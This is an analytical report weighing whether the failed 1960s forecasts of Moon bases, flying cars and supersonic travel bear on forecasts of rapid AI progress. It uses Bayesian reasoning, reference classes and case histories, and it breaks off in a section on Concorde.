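# Slow progress in some technologies since the 1960s as evidence about rapid progress in AI

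## What was promised in the 1960s, and the argument drawn from it

In the 1960s many scientists, officials and journalists expected that by 2000 people would live on the Moon, cross oceans in supersonic airliners and have almost unlimited cheap nuclear power. Most of that did not happen. Some people now expect artificial intelligence to match skilled human workers within a few years. A common reply, which this report calls the argument from unmet promises, is that the mid-century technology forecasts failed, so forecasts that advanced AI will arrive soon deserve the same disbelief.

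In June 2008 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum ran a special report on "the singularity" and asked scientists and technologists whether they believed in it. The blog Science Fiction Biology (2008) lists Gordon Moore of Intel and Steven Pinker, a cognitive scientist at Harvard, among those asked. Pinker answered that domed cities, jet-pack commuting and nuclear-powered cars had never arrived, and that he did not believe in a coming singularity either. Pinker (2009) made much the same case in *If You Insist*, written for the online salon Edge, with examples that included meat grown in dishes and the missions to Jupiter and humanlike mainframe computers of the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

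Two of those examples are now out of date. Singapore approved the sale of cultured meat in 2020, and computers can now hold a fluent conversation. But they did so about twenty years later than in the film, and a defender of the argument could fairly count that delay in its favour.

The singularity that Pinker dismissed in 2008 was also a much larger claim than capable AI. Zorpette and Horgan (2008), in *The Singularity*, describe a process that begins when engineers build a computer smarter than humans. Each machine then produces a smarter one within weeks or days, and explosive economic growth follows. *Waiting for the Rapture*, IEEE Spectrum's introduction to the special report, also describes the belief that people could escape death by uploading their minds into computers. A person can find all of this fanciful and still expect AI to do most office work in five years' time.

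### What informed people expected

Professional forecasts are better evidence of what was promised in the 1960s than popular images of the future, such as domed cities and jet packs, for which nobody in particular was accountable. The RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute with close ties to the US Air Force, ran one of the most systematic forecasting exercises. For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) approached about 150 experts and got answers from 82, whom they divided into six panels on subjects ranging from scientific breakthroughs to future weapons. Each panel answered four questionnaires, roughly two months apart. Between rounds, Gordon and Helmer told the experts how the group had answered and asked those who disagreed for their reasons. RAND called this the Delphi technique.

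The experts estimated the probability that each possible invention would appear in successive periods, and Gordon and Helmer calculated the date by which each expert thought it had an even chance of existing. The median date for reliable weather forecasts was 1975. For widespread use of personality-control drugs, it was 2050 in one round and 2000 in the next, after Gordon and Helmer made the question more precise. Some of these dates were evidently very uncertain, and Gordon and Helmer did not claim they were reliable.

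The press left out this caution. According to Time's 1966 essay *The Futurists*, 82 scientists in the RAND study agreed that a permanent Moon base would exist long before 2000 and that men would by then have landed on Mars. But 82 was the total for all six panels. Each panel returned an average of 14.5 questionnaires a round, so the agreement about the Moon probably came from about fifteen people. Of the 82 participants, 42 were RAND staff or consultants.

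Even so, the expectation was fairly common. Gizmodo's *Hubert H. Humphrey's Year 2000 (1967)* reproduces a list of predictions that the US vice president published in *The Futurist* magazine, and the list also includes men on Mars. Half a century later, RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman 2020) identified some of RAND's own forecasts that had come true and some that had not. The table compares some of these expectations with the situation today.

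| Expected by 2000 | Whose account | Today |
|---|---|---|
| A permanent Moon base; people on Mars | Time | Neither |
| Passenger travel by ballistic rocket, anywhere on Earth in 40 minutes | Time | None |
| Control of the weather, at least by region | Gizmodo | Cloud seeding, with modest effects |
| The virtual end of bacterial and viral disease | Gizmodo | Smallpox is gone; most others remain |
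| Robots that cook, wash up, vacuum and mow | Time | Robots vacuum and mow; few homes have one that cooks |
| Only a tenth of Americans at work | Time | Nearly half of them work |
| Artificial organs in common use | Time | They keep some patients alive; transplants are routine |
| The contents of libraries, at home, on demand | Time | Yes |
| Office work from home | Time | Yes |
| Automatic translation between languages | Bauman | Yes |

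Most of the predicted technologies that fully arrived move information, while most of those still missing would have transported people or changed the weather. Time's essay does not mention flying cars, jet packs or domed cities. Its closest prediction, from the media theorist Marshall McLuhan and others, was that hovercraft would make the wheel obsolete.

### What "advanced AI" and "rapid" mean

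Advanced AI is AI that can do most of the intellectual work that skilled people do. Writers often call it artificial general intelligence (AGI), but they differ over how much the term covers. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), by two political scientists at Georgetown University, uses it loosely for AI that matches or surpasses human-level intelligence "across a range of different tasks". That is a lower bar, because a system could excel at a range of tasks and still fall well short of doing most of what a lawyer or an engineer does in a week.

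For this argument, progress is rapid if the abilities of AI systems improve fast enough to bring advanced AI within years rather than several decades. How far AI then changes the economy is a separate question, which may not be answered until much later. In his 2009 piece, Pinker asked who really wants to call a help line about a refrigerator, and wrote that the effects of a technology depend on billions of people's judgments of its costs and benefits as well as on what the gadgets do.

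The sceptics in Time's 1966 essay granted that shopping from home by video phone was entirely feasible, but they were sure it would flop because, they said, women like to get out of the house and handle the merchandise. Their prediction was wrong, although it is true that people don't always adopt a technology just because it is feasible.

The distinction between what a technology can do and whether people use it matters because several of the famous disappointments concern use. Bell Aerosystems flew a man with a rocket pack in 1961, but people never began commuting by rocket pack. This is evidence about what people will pay for and put up with. A conclusion about what AI systems will be *able* to do needs a further argument, which people who cite jet packs seldom give.

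### Three arguments under one name

People who bring up the missing Moon base may have any of three arguments in mind.

The track-record version of the argument is that technology forecasters are usually wrong, so AI forecasters probably are too. Edge's *Leading thinkers predict technologies that will turn the world upside-down* (2008) gives the newspaper version, citing flying cars, personal jetpacks and holidays on the Moon as evidence that futurologists are "doomed to fail". A few notorious failures are not enough to support this argument. A fair count must show that the old forecasts failed at a high rate, and people must be making today's AI forecasts in a similar way.

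A fair count of 1960s predictions would include those of people like Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a policy-research centre. Its clients included the US Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission, according to Time's *The Shape of Tomorrow*. Muehlhauser (2017) describes Kahn and Wiener's 1967 book *The Year 2000* as among the most famous and respected products of professional futurism. Kahn's list of likely innovations included programmed dreams and artificial moons to light the night, as well as pocket telephones and home computers.

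The argument also works only if forecasters' errors lean toward expecting too much. If they erred in both directions, their record is a reason for wide uncertainty about AI, including the chance that it comes sooner than most people think. Some experts did expect too little. As Time's essay recalled, leading American scientists derided the idea of an accurate intercontinental missile soon after the Second World War, and Britain's Astronomer Royal called space travel "utter bilge" in 1956, a year before Sputnik. RAND's experts expected a world population of 8 billion by 2100; Bauman put the actual figure at 7.8 billion in 2020. Pinker wrote in 2009 that he had little faith in anyone's ability to predict what will change everything. That view is reasonable, but it fits poorly with giving the singularity no credence at all, which is a fairly bold prediction.

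The stagnation form of the argument holds that technology in general has slowed since about 1970, so AI will probably be slow as well. It does not rely on claims about forecasters. The investor Peter Thiel and the essayist Freddie deBoer have each argued for a version of the slowdown. The economist John Kay raises the milder possibility that technology moves no faster now than it used to. He points out that someone who lived from 1860 to 1960 would have seen cars and aeroplanes replace the horse and electricity come into the home, and might well have lived that long thanks to the defeat of smallpox and contaminated water.

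The stagnation form of the argument is evidence against rapid progress in AI only if the slowdown is real and its causes also apply to AI. Fisher and Severini offer a simple scheme for thinking about the first condition, in which new ideas push technology forward and bottlenecks hold it back. If bottlenecks grow faster than innovations, technology stagnates; if the two grow at the same rate, progress is steady; and if innovations grow faster, progress feeds on itself and leads to something like the singularity. But their scheme describes technology as a whole. A single field can advance rapidly for a decade while technology overall stagnates, if that field's own bottlenecks ease, and its progress will barely show in an average over all fields.

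The remaining form of the argument, the saturation form, is that fast trends end, as the rise in travel speed did, so AI's will end too. The programmer and essayist Maciej Cegłowski has drawn this parallel between AI and aircraft. Such trends are usually described as S-curves, which start slowly, climb steeply and then flatten as they near some limit. Few people deny that particular trends behave like this. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who did most to popularise the singularity, accepts that every individual technology does, but holds that a new one takes over as each old one flattens, so overall progress keeps accelerating. His long-standing critic Theodore Modis, who has spent a career fitting S-curves to data, thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the steep middle of one large S-curve for endless growth.

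The saturation form of the argument therefore works only if progress flattens before advanced AI arrives and no successor technology continues the trend. It is hard to tell from the middle of a curve where it will level off. Fisher and Severini report that in 2005 Modis fitted such a curve to the spread of the internet and expected use to settle at around 72%, though Modis called the figure notional; in the United States, use is now about 92%. SelfAwarePatterns' *Is the singularity right around the corner?* (2019) suggested that Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, might end between 2020 and 2025, once chip features had shrunk to 7 nanometres. Chipmakers have since sold generations that they label 5, 3 and 2 nanometres, though the labels no longer measure any actual feature. These misses don't rule out a ceiling, but they show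 how easily a person can misjudge the level at which growth will stop, even when they are right that it will.

A person can accept one of these arguments and reject the others. Modis believes in saturation, but he forecasts technology professionally, so he presumably does not think such forecasting is hopeless. According to Fisher and Severini, the philosopher Margaret Boden distrusts all long-range technological prediction, which is as much a reason to doubt a forecast of stagnation as a forecast of takeoff. Kurzweil accepts the S-curves but denies that there has been a slowdown. Someone could also think that innovation has been sluggish since 1970, that AI is the exception, and that the experts' dates for AI are about right.

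The forms of the argument are in some tension with each other. Anyone who says that AI progress will level off by some date, or stay slow for decades, is making a technology forecast. If such forecasts usually fail, that is a reason to doubt this one too.

The same fact can also count differently for different forms of the argument. If an invention arrives twenty years late and then spreads everywhere, it supports the track-record form, as another forecast that was too early, but counts slightly against the stagnation form, because the invention did arrive.

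### How much rests on beliefs about history

Fisher and Severini think that arguments over AI's future depend mostly on beliefs about past technology. They see the prominent disputes as "subjective, philosophical disagreements" about how technology changes over time, much more than as disagreements about the machines. They call those who expect AGI to transform society "transformationalists" and those who doubt it "skeptics". They say everyone in the debate must take a position, openly or not, on three matters: whether non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, over what span of time it makes sense to predict technology, and whether innovation will accelerate, hold steady or stall.

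Fisher and Severini base their evidence on a reading of what leading writers have argued, from the historian Henry Adams onward. In 1909, Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal output and predicted that progress would look like a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest. Such a reading can show what people like Kurzweil base their case on, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary AI researchers. Fisher and Severini suspect that singularity thinking also lies behind the expert surveys that more careful writers cite, and they note that about 68% of the respondents came through conferences that the pollsters ran. That is a fair worry about the sample, but it doesn't show why the respondents answered as they did.

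They also set a rather high bar for transformationalists. They think anyone who expects AGI soon must argue, among other things, that technology will keep progressing exponentially. Kurzweil's case does depend on that, but a forecaster who starts from the measured improvement of AI systems needs only those systems to keep improving for some years, regardless of progress in aircraft or power stations.

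If Fisher and Severini are even partly right, many opinions about AI depend on what people believe about the history of technology, and the failed promises of the 1960s are the part of that history that nearly everyone knows. Fisher and Severini doubt that the underlying questions have scientific answers, but some of those questions surely do, at least in part. Researchers can count how many of the old forecasts came true, measure whether computing has improved faster than transport, and check whether productivity growth fell after 1970.

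## When the failure of one technology is evidence about another

How strongly failed forecasts about other technologies bear on AI depends on whether anything connects them to AI, so even a perfect count of the failures would not be enough to determine it. Probability theory gives a way to work out how much a connection strengthens the evidence.

Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a belief when new evidence comes in. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A claim with a probability of 0.2 has odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. The rule is a single multiplication:

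odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. A ratio of 3 turns odds of 1 to 4 into 3 to 4, which is a probability of about 0.43. A ratio below 1 lowers the odds, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged, however striking the evidence seems.

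If aviation and computing advance independently, flying cars are just as likely to be missing whether or not advanced AI will arrive within the next twenty years. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the missing flying cars are not evidence either way. Adding the missing Moon base and jet packs doesn't change this, because each also has a ratio of 1 and the combined ratio is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1.

The failures are evidence about AI only if they share a cause with what will happen to AI. That cause could be a general slowdown (the stagnation form of the argument), a habit of over-optimism among experts (the track-record form) or a pattern in how technologies mature (the saturation form).

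### A worked example

As an example with invented numbers, suppose there is a 0.3 probability that a general slowdown has been holding technology back since about 1970. Advanced AI arrives within the period with probability 0.2 if there is a slowdown and 0.5 if there isn't. The overall probability of AI is then 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.41.

Someone with these beliefs then learns that a whole group of promised technologies stalled, and judges this 3.5 times as likely if there is a general slowdown as if there is not. The odds on a slowdown rise from 3:7 to 3:2, a probability of 0.6. The probability of AI becomes 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.32.

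So the stalled technologies reduce AI's chance by nine percentage points, which is a real reduction but far too small to justify disbelief. Further failures could never push the figure below 0.2, because that is AI's chance if the slowdown is certain.

The nine points come from multiplying the rise in the probability of a slowdown (0.3) by the difference a slowdown makes to AI's chances (0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3).

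Computing kept improving quickly while airliners stopped getting faster, so a slowdown may well have spared computing. If the chance of that is even, the probability of AI given a slowdown rises to 0.35, halfway between 0.2 and 0.5, and the same evidence lowers the overall probability only from 0.455 to 0.41. If the slowdown certainly spared computing, the evidence doesn't change the overall probability. And if aircraft stalled partly because engineers and investors left for computing, the absence of flying cars is weak evidence *for* AI.

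Technologies that stalled for the same reason are not independent evidence of a general slowdown. Three independent signs of a slowdown, each with a likelihood ratio of 3.5, would multiply the odds by about 43 and make the slowdown 95% probable. But suppose that Moon bases, supersonic airliners and flying cars all stalled because moving heavy things fast takes a lot of expensive fuel. The price of fuel, which has little to do with software, would then explain all three failures without any general slowdown.

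### Once AI's own progress is visible

Parents' heights are a decent guide to a boy's height if nobody has measured him. Once somebody has, the parents' heights add no information about his current height, although they still help predict how much more he will grow. Philosophers and statisticians say that the measurement *screens off* the parents' heights.

The invented example can show the same thing for AI. Suppose that a slowdown affects the probability of advanced AI only through the current rate of AI progress, which is either fast or slow. Advanced AI arrives within the period with probability 0.6 if progress is fast and 0.1 if it is slow. Progress is fast with probability 0.8 if there is no slowdown and 0.2 if there is. These figures give the same probabilities of advanced AI as before, which were 0.5 without a slowdown (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1) and 0.2 with one (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1).

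Now suppose someone measures AI progress. The probability of advanced AI becomes 0.6 if progress is fast and 0.1 if it is slow. Nothing learned afterwards about flying cars changes either figure.

Stalled progress in distant technologies can still matter if it bears on whether fast progress in AI will last. Suppose that fast progress leads to advanced AI with probability 0.6 if there is no slowdown but only 0.4 if there is one, because slowdowns tend to reach every field eventually. The stalled technologies lower the probability of advanced AI from about 0.58 to about 0.55. The effect is small partly because fast progress in AI is evidence against a slowdown that reaches AI, and in this example it brings the probability of a slowdown back down from 0.6 to about 0.27.

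This leaves the saturation form of the argument stronger than the stagnation form. People who hold the stagnation form mostly expect AI progress to be slow, which people can check directly, whereas those who hold the saturation form can accept that progress is fast and still expect it to stop.

The measured rate of AI progress fully screens off the evidence from other technologies only if it measures the right thing. If AI systems improve quickly on test questions but much more slowly at the work that lawyers and engineers do, the measured rate is a poor guide to advanced AI, and the evidence from other technologies still has some weight.

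### Which past cases AI belongs with

To choose numbers like the 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, forecasters often start from a base rate, the share of similar past cases that turned out a given way. But every event is similar to many different sets of cases, which can have different base rates. An insurer who classes John Smith as a 50-year-old Englishman will get a higher probability that he lives to 61 than one who classes him as a 50-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

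AI's base rate changes just as easily with the choice of reference class. Of ten things that Time, Hubert Humphrey and RAND's experts expected, from Moon bases to automatic translation, three have fully arrived. If AI belongs with hyped technologies in general, its base rate is therefore 30%. If it belongs with computing technologies, which on this list are online libraries, office work from home and automatic translation, the base rate is 100%. Counting the household robot as a computing technology lowers that to 75%. These percentages are unreliable because the list is short and hand-picked, but the choice of reference class also changes the base rate in longer lists.

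Fisher and Severini note that economists often treat AI as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that can spread through the whole economy as steam power and electricity did. Every established general-purpose technology succeeded, but only because a technology has to succeed to be called one. The class of hyped technologies is skewed toward failures, because people rarely keep calling a technology hyped after it succeeds. In both cases the outcome helps determine which technologies belong to the class, so the base rate is partly circular.

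Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of the reference class problem affect all the main theories of probability that give any real guidance, not only those that define probabilities as frequencies. Part of his solution is to treat every probability as conditional. John Smith has one chance of reaching 61 given that he is English and another given that he is English and ill, but no single true chance. On this view, "the probability of advanced AI by 2040" is incomplete until someone adds what it is conditional on. Hájek concedes that this doesn't settle what to condition on when making a decision.

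It is natural to use everything relevant that one knows when choosing a class of technologies to compare AI with. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, writing about this kind of problem in 1949, recommended the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. But a class defined by everything people know about AI has only AI in it, and the outcome for AI is still unknown.

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) denies that this is a real problem. It treats a probability as the output of a prediction method and recommends choosing a method that is calibrated on the cases one cares about. A method is calibrated on a set of cases if its probabilities add up to the number of events that happen, so that about thirty of a hundred events forecast at 30% occur.

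That is good advice for an insurer, who can check forecasts against thousands of deaths, but it is much less useful for the first arrival of advanced AI, which will happen only once. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review published by RAND, list the lack of resolved forecasts to calibrate against as one of the field's main weaknesses. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* itself accepts that calibration is too much to hope for when someone makes only a few grave decisions. Good calibration in the past is therefore some reason to trust a forecast, but not a strong one.

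### An attempt with explicit numbers

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person learns only how much effort has gone into AI and that AGI has not yet arrived. Davidson defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money.

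Davidson treats each year of research as a trial with an unknown chance of success. If the chance for the first year was 1 in N, then after n years of failure the chance for the next year is 1 in (N + n). For example, a starting chance of 1 in 300 falls to 1 in 364 after the 64 years to 2020. The chance of success in the sixteen years from 2021 to 2036 is 16/(N + 79), so the result depends almost entirely on N. Davidson got values for N from four reference classes, and the table shows the result for each.

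| Reference class | Chance of success in the first year | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field tried to build | 1 in 3,000 (lowest) | 0.5% |
| | 1 in 300 (conservative) | 4% |
| | 1 in 50 (optimistic) | 12% |
| Technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | At most 1 in 100 | At most 9% |
| Developments that transformed work and society | At most 1 in 130 | At most 8% |
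| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | 6% |

The largest answer is more than twenty times the smallest, and both come from the same class. Davidson thinks that class is the most relevant of the four, but he admits that his list of examples is skewed towards fields that succeeded. He calls all four arguments fairly weak.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a trial. Under Davidson's central assumptions, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4% if a trial is a calendar year, 8% if trials track the growth in total research effort, and 15% if they track the growth in the computing power used to train the largest systems. Effort and computing power were growing fast, so there are more trials in the same sixteen years under the last two definitions. Davidson settled on about 8% and thought anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

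These probabilities are low, and a sceptic could reasonably cite them. But even AI's own failure to arrive by 2020 did little to lower them. A probability below about 5% comes mostly from thinking, before any research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years. Davidson also left out how capable AI systems had become and how quickly they were improving. He notes that such evidence could change the answer, and it could raise or lower the probability. Only the person in isolation, who lacks this evidence, has a good reason to rely on reference classes alone.

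Estimates vary far more for other questions about AI. Freitas Groff (2023) collected reference classes for the risk of catastrophe from superhuman AI. One of them used the share of the world's resources that a newly dominant species comes to control, with humans as the model. The estimates run from almost zero to 50%, depending on how one measures that share. Their weighted arithmetic mean is about 6% and their weighted geometric mean is about 0.014%, so the choice of average alone changes the answer by a factor of more than 400.

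### The outside view

People who compare AI with flying cars often say they are taking the outside view, which means predicting from how similar cases turned out and ignoring most of the details of the case at hand. Someone who takes the inside view predicts from those details. The entry *Inside vs. outside view* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, cites a 1993 paper by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleague Dan Lovallo.

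The outside view has a respectable record. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes the team that won a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. The team ran a randomised trial of an hour's training in the outside view, probabilistic reasoning and ways to avoid bias. Because the training combined all three, the trial can't isolate what the outside view contributed. The tournament's questions were also mostly about world politics over the following year or so, where close precedents are much easier to find than for advanced AI.

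The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo once urged people to use the outside view far more, but later changed his mind. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, complains that the phrase has come to cover extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias and finding an idea too weird. He guesses that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class at all. People then treat the evidence for reference classes as support for methods that nobody has tested in the same way. He cites Davidson's four classes as a real example of reference-class forecasting. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had objected in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010) that people use the phrase to cut off debate when they know far too little to justify stopping.

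A reviewer of Kokotajlo's post disagreed that the phrase should go, arguing that misuse is a poor reason to give up a useful term and that asking people what they mean by it would be enough. Another reader kept the two labels to mark the difference between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms, without assuming that either was better.

The usual comparison of AI with flying cars falls well short of reference class forecasting. Kokotajlo would call it an analogy, which is like a reference class but with fewer cases and looser similarities. Flying cars resemble AI mainly in that magazines promised both. An analogy can still be good, but anyone defending it has to show that the second technology shares whatever made the first one fail.

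### Whether the present can be special

Freddie deBoer avoided choosing among technologies by using all of human history as the reference class. *The Temporal Copernican Principle* (2024) borrows cosmologists' assumption that humans have no privileged position in space. DeBoer thinks people should be equally modest about their position in time. Modern humans have existed for about 250,000 years, and he allows them another 50,000. A long life of 100 years is, he writes, about 0.33% of that span. He therefore considers it a very bad bet to assume that the great turning point falls within such a short period.

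DeBoer's figure of 0.33% is ten times too high. *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, Scott Alexander's reply the same year, points out that 100 years out of 300,000 is 0.033%. The error made deBoer's case look weaker than his own premises allow. He accepts that extraordinary evidence could show that the present is special, and a lower prior means that evidence must be stronger. Reaching even odds takes a likelihood ratio of about 300 from a prior of 0.33%, and about 3,000 from 0.033%.

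Alexander's main objection is that 0.033% would be right only for events that are equally likely in any year, such as asteroid strikes. The chance that the greatest playwright was born in a given period depends on how many people were alive then, and about 7% of all the humans who have ever lived are alive now. New technologies depend on technological and economic progress, and most years of human history had very little of it, so the invention of nuclear weapons was not equally likely in every year.

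Davidson ran into the same issue when he tried counting trials from 5000 BC. If every year counts equally and the chance of success in the first year is 1 in 100, then after nearly seven thousand years of failure, the chance that AGI arrives by 2036 is only 0.22%. If years are instead weighted by their technological progress, those before 1956 count as only about 139 trials, and the chance rises to 5%.

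Alexander estimated how much of all progress so far had happened during deBoer's lifetime. He got about 66% measured by the absolute rise in world output, 20% by proportional growth in output, and 15% by proportional growth in total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital). He settled on 15% as the chance that the most important advance so far falls within a given modern lifetime. Changes on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions have happened twice, so he doubled this to get roughly a 30% chance of another one in a lifetime.

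The 30% figure is rough. Alexander estimated the productivity share by eye from a graph and treated a share of past progress as the chance of a future event, which works only if the coming decades bring roughly as much progress as recent ones did. deBoer rejects that assumption because he thinks growth fell sharply from about 1970. The figure also supports fast AI less than it seems to, since 30% spread evenly over an eighty-year life is about 4% a decade, although that is the chance of an economic revolution and not just of capable AI.

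With a prior like that, we would still need good evidence to think advanced AI is likely within a few years. But the evidence doesn't have to be miraculous, and it can quickly outweigh a low prior. Alexander's example is a baby with a 0.05% chance of being born in Los Angeles. If the baby looks out of the maternity ward window and sees the Hollywood sign, the 0.05% hardly matters any more.

deBoer also warns that people are inclined to think their own time important because they think that they are important. He is probably right, and it is a reason to give little weight to the feeling that history is about to turn, which people would have whether or not it was. The same can't be said of a measurement of what AI systems can do, provided that it would have come out differently if they had stopped improving.

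## Case histories: why Moon flights, flying cars, supersonic airliners and nuclear power stalled

Moon flights, flying cars, supersonic airliners and nuclear power are four stalled technologies whose histories are documented well enough to show why they stalled. Engineers built working machines in all four cases. Astronauts walked on the Moon, a car with detachable wings received a government certificate, Concorde carried passengers for 27 years, and reactors still supply nearly a fifth of American electricity. The forecasts failed because most of these machines never became cheap or common.

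### Flights to the Moon

President Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing in May 1961, weeks after the Soviet Union put the first person into orbit. His aim was mostly political. In a recorded meeting in November 1962, he told James Webb, the head of NASA, that he was "not that interested in space" and that beating the Soviet Union was what justified the expense. NASA landed its first two astronauts in July 1969 and another ten by the end of 1972, and nobody has landed since.

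NASA's share of the federal budget peaked at about 4.4% in 1966. It fell to about 2.3% by 1969, the year of the first landing, and below 1% by 1975, and in recent years it has been around 0.4%. NASA halted production of the Saturn V, the rocket that carried astronauts to the Moon, in 1968, and cancelled the last three planned landings in 1970. The cuts began before anyone had reached the Moon, so a technical disappointment can't have caused them. The United States had funded the program to beat the Soviet Union to the Moon, and once it was clearly winning, Congress wanted to spend the money on other things.

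Time's essay about a permanent Moon base appeared in 1966, the year NASA's share of the federal budget peaked. Anyone who assumed that NASA would keep that share was expecting about ten times its current share.

Moon flights cost so much largely because a rocket has to lift its own fuel. The rocket equation gives the penalty:

mass before the burn ÷ mass after it = e^(speed gained ÷ exhaust speed)

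Reaching a low orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. If the exhaust leaves at 3.5 kilometres per second, the rocket must weigh about 15 times as much at launch as it does on reaching orbit, so propellant must make up about 93% of its launch mass. Each further kilometre per second raises the launch mass by a third. A Saturn V weighed almost 3,000 tonnes at launch, and the capsule that returned to Earth weighed about five tonnes.

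Engineers can do little to reduce the fuel a rocket needs, because chemistry limits the exhaust speed. The best hydrogen engines of the 1960s reached about 4.4 kilometres per second, and the best today reach about 4.6. The rocket equation therefore explains why a Moon flight needs a very rich and determined customer. But the equation was the same in 1969 as in 1973, so it doesn't explain why the US government stopped paying for the flights, which it did for political reasons.

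The US government is again paying to send astronauts to the Moon. Artemis II, the first crewed flight of NASA's programme to return there, took off on 1 April 2026 with four astronauts. They flew past the Moon and came home without landing on it or orbiting it (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), and NASA reported that they had travelled farther from Earth than any humans before them. The flight repeated only part of what the United States did in 1968, when Apollo 8 orbited the Moon.

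NASA had planned to land on the Moon on the next flight, Artemis III. That plan changed in February 2026, when an independent safety panel objected that the mission would try too many things for the first time (CBS News, *NASA announces major overhaul of Artemis moon program amid safety concerns, delays*). Under the current plan, set out in October (NASA, 2026), Artemis III will go only to Earth orbit in 2027 to practise docking with test versions of two commercial landers, and Artemis IV will attempt the landing in 2028.

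That date could easily slip. Space.com's *Artemis 3 has been pushed to late 2027* points out that both landers must refuel in orbit, and as of April 2026 nobody had transferred super-cold propellant between two spacecraft. NASA also wants each lander to land on the Moon and take off again without a crew before it carries astronauts. The programme has cost $93 billion since 2012, according to Inverse's *Artemis 2028 Moon Landing Is On Track* (2026), and each launch costs another $2 billion to $4 billion.

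### Flying cars

Waldo Waterman, a Californian aviator, flew a flying car in 1937. Molt Taylor's Aerocar, which could tow its wings and tail as a trailer, first flew in 1949 and won a US civil certificate in 1956. Taylor built about half a dozen.

The Aerocar was a mediocre car and a mediocre aeroplane, since each half carried the other around as dead weight. It also needed a runway. The flying car of popular imagination rises from the driveway, and that takes a great deal of power. The minimum power needed to hover is

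power = √(lift³ ÷ (2 × air density × rotor area))

A one-tonne machine with a helicopter-sized rotor ten metres across needs at least about 70 kilowatts to hover. With only ten square metres of rotor, about what would fit in a parking space, it needs at least about 200 kilowatts. Real machines need perhaps 40% more than these minimums. A car on a motorway uses about 20 kilowatts. Smaller rotors also have to push the air down much faster, at up to about 40 metres per second, which is hurricane speed. That would be very loud, and unpleasant for anyone standing nearby.

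Flying cars would also demand more of their drivers than ordinary cars do. A US private pilot needs at least 40 hours of flight training, and most take longer. Private flying in the United States still has about one fatal accident per 100,000 hours flown, roughly twenty times the rate for driving. A pilot whose engine fails or who runs into fog can't pull over, as a motorist usually can.

J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who has worked on nanotechnology, thinks engineers could have solved these problems if society had let them. In *Where Is My Flying Car?* (2018) he points to the collapse of the industry that would have built flying cars. American manufacturers shipped almost 18,000 private and business aeroplanes in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Hall largely blames lawsuits against manufacturers and the cost of satisfying regulators.

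Hall's larger argument is about energy. The energy available to industrial societies grew by about 7% a year for a very long time, a trend he names after Henry Adams, but energy use per American stopped growing in the 1970s. Hall reviewed the technologies that mid-century writers had expected and found that those needing the most energy had fallen furthest short. He blames the end of energy growth on the regulation of nuclear power and on a culture that came to see energy use as a vice.

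The pattern he found is probably real, and it fits the forecasts from Time, Hubert Humphrey and RAND, where most of the predictions that came true were about technologies that move information. The explanation is less certain. Energy use per person levelled off just as oil prices quadrupled, and people responded partly by wasting less. Americans now get more light, cooling and miles of travel from the same amount of fuel, so flat energy use doesn't necessarily mean that progress stopped. Technologies that use a lot of energy also tend to be heavy, noisy and dangerous to bystanders, and any of these traits could have held them back.

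The history of light aircraft offers a rough test of the claim about lawsuits. In 1994 Congress barred most suits over accidents in small aircraft more than 18 years old. Manufacturers partly recovered, but they shipped only about 2,800 aeroplanes in 2000 and never got back to even a quarter of the 1978 figure. Liability was therefore probably one cause, along with fuel prices and the high interest rates of the early 1980s. Countries with different courts and regulators don't have flying cars either. Hall could reply that a thriving American industry would have solved the noise and piloting problems for everyone, which is possible but hard to check.

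The closest thing to a revival of the flying car is the electric air taxi, which hovers on several rotors while computers keep it stable. In October 2023, China's regulator certified the EHang EH216-S, a two-seater that flies without a pilot. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted rules for pilots and operators of such aircraft in 2024. At the end of 2025, the two leading American developers, Joby and Archer, were still working toward certification. Both plan to have professional pilots fly their taxis between fixed landing sites, which would avoid the problem of pilot skill because owners would not have to fly the aircraft themselves.

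### Supersonic airliners

Aircraft speeds had risen for half a century when Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde, which would cruise at twice the speed of sound. The British committee that recommended a supersonic airliner had estimated a market for 150 to 500, but only 14 Concordes entered service.

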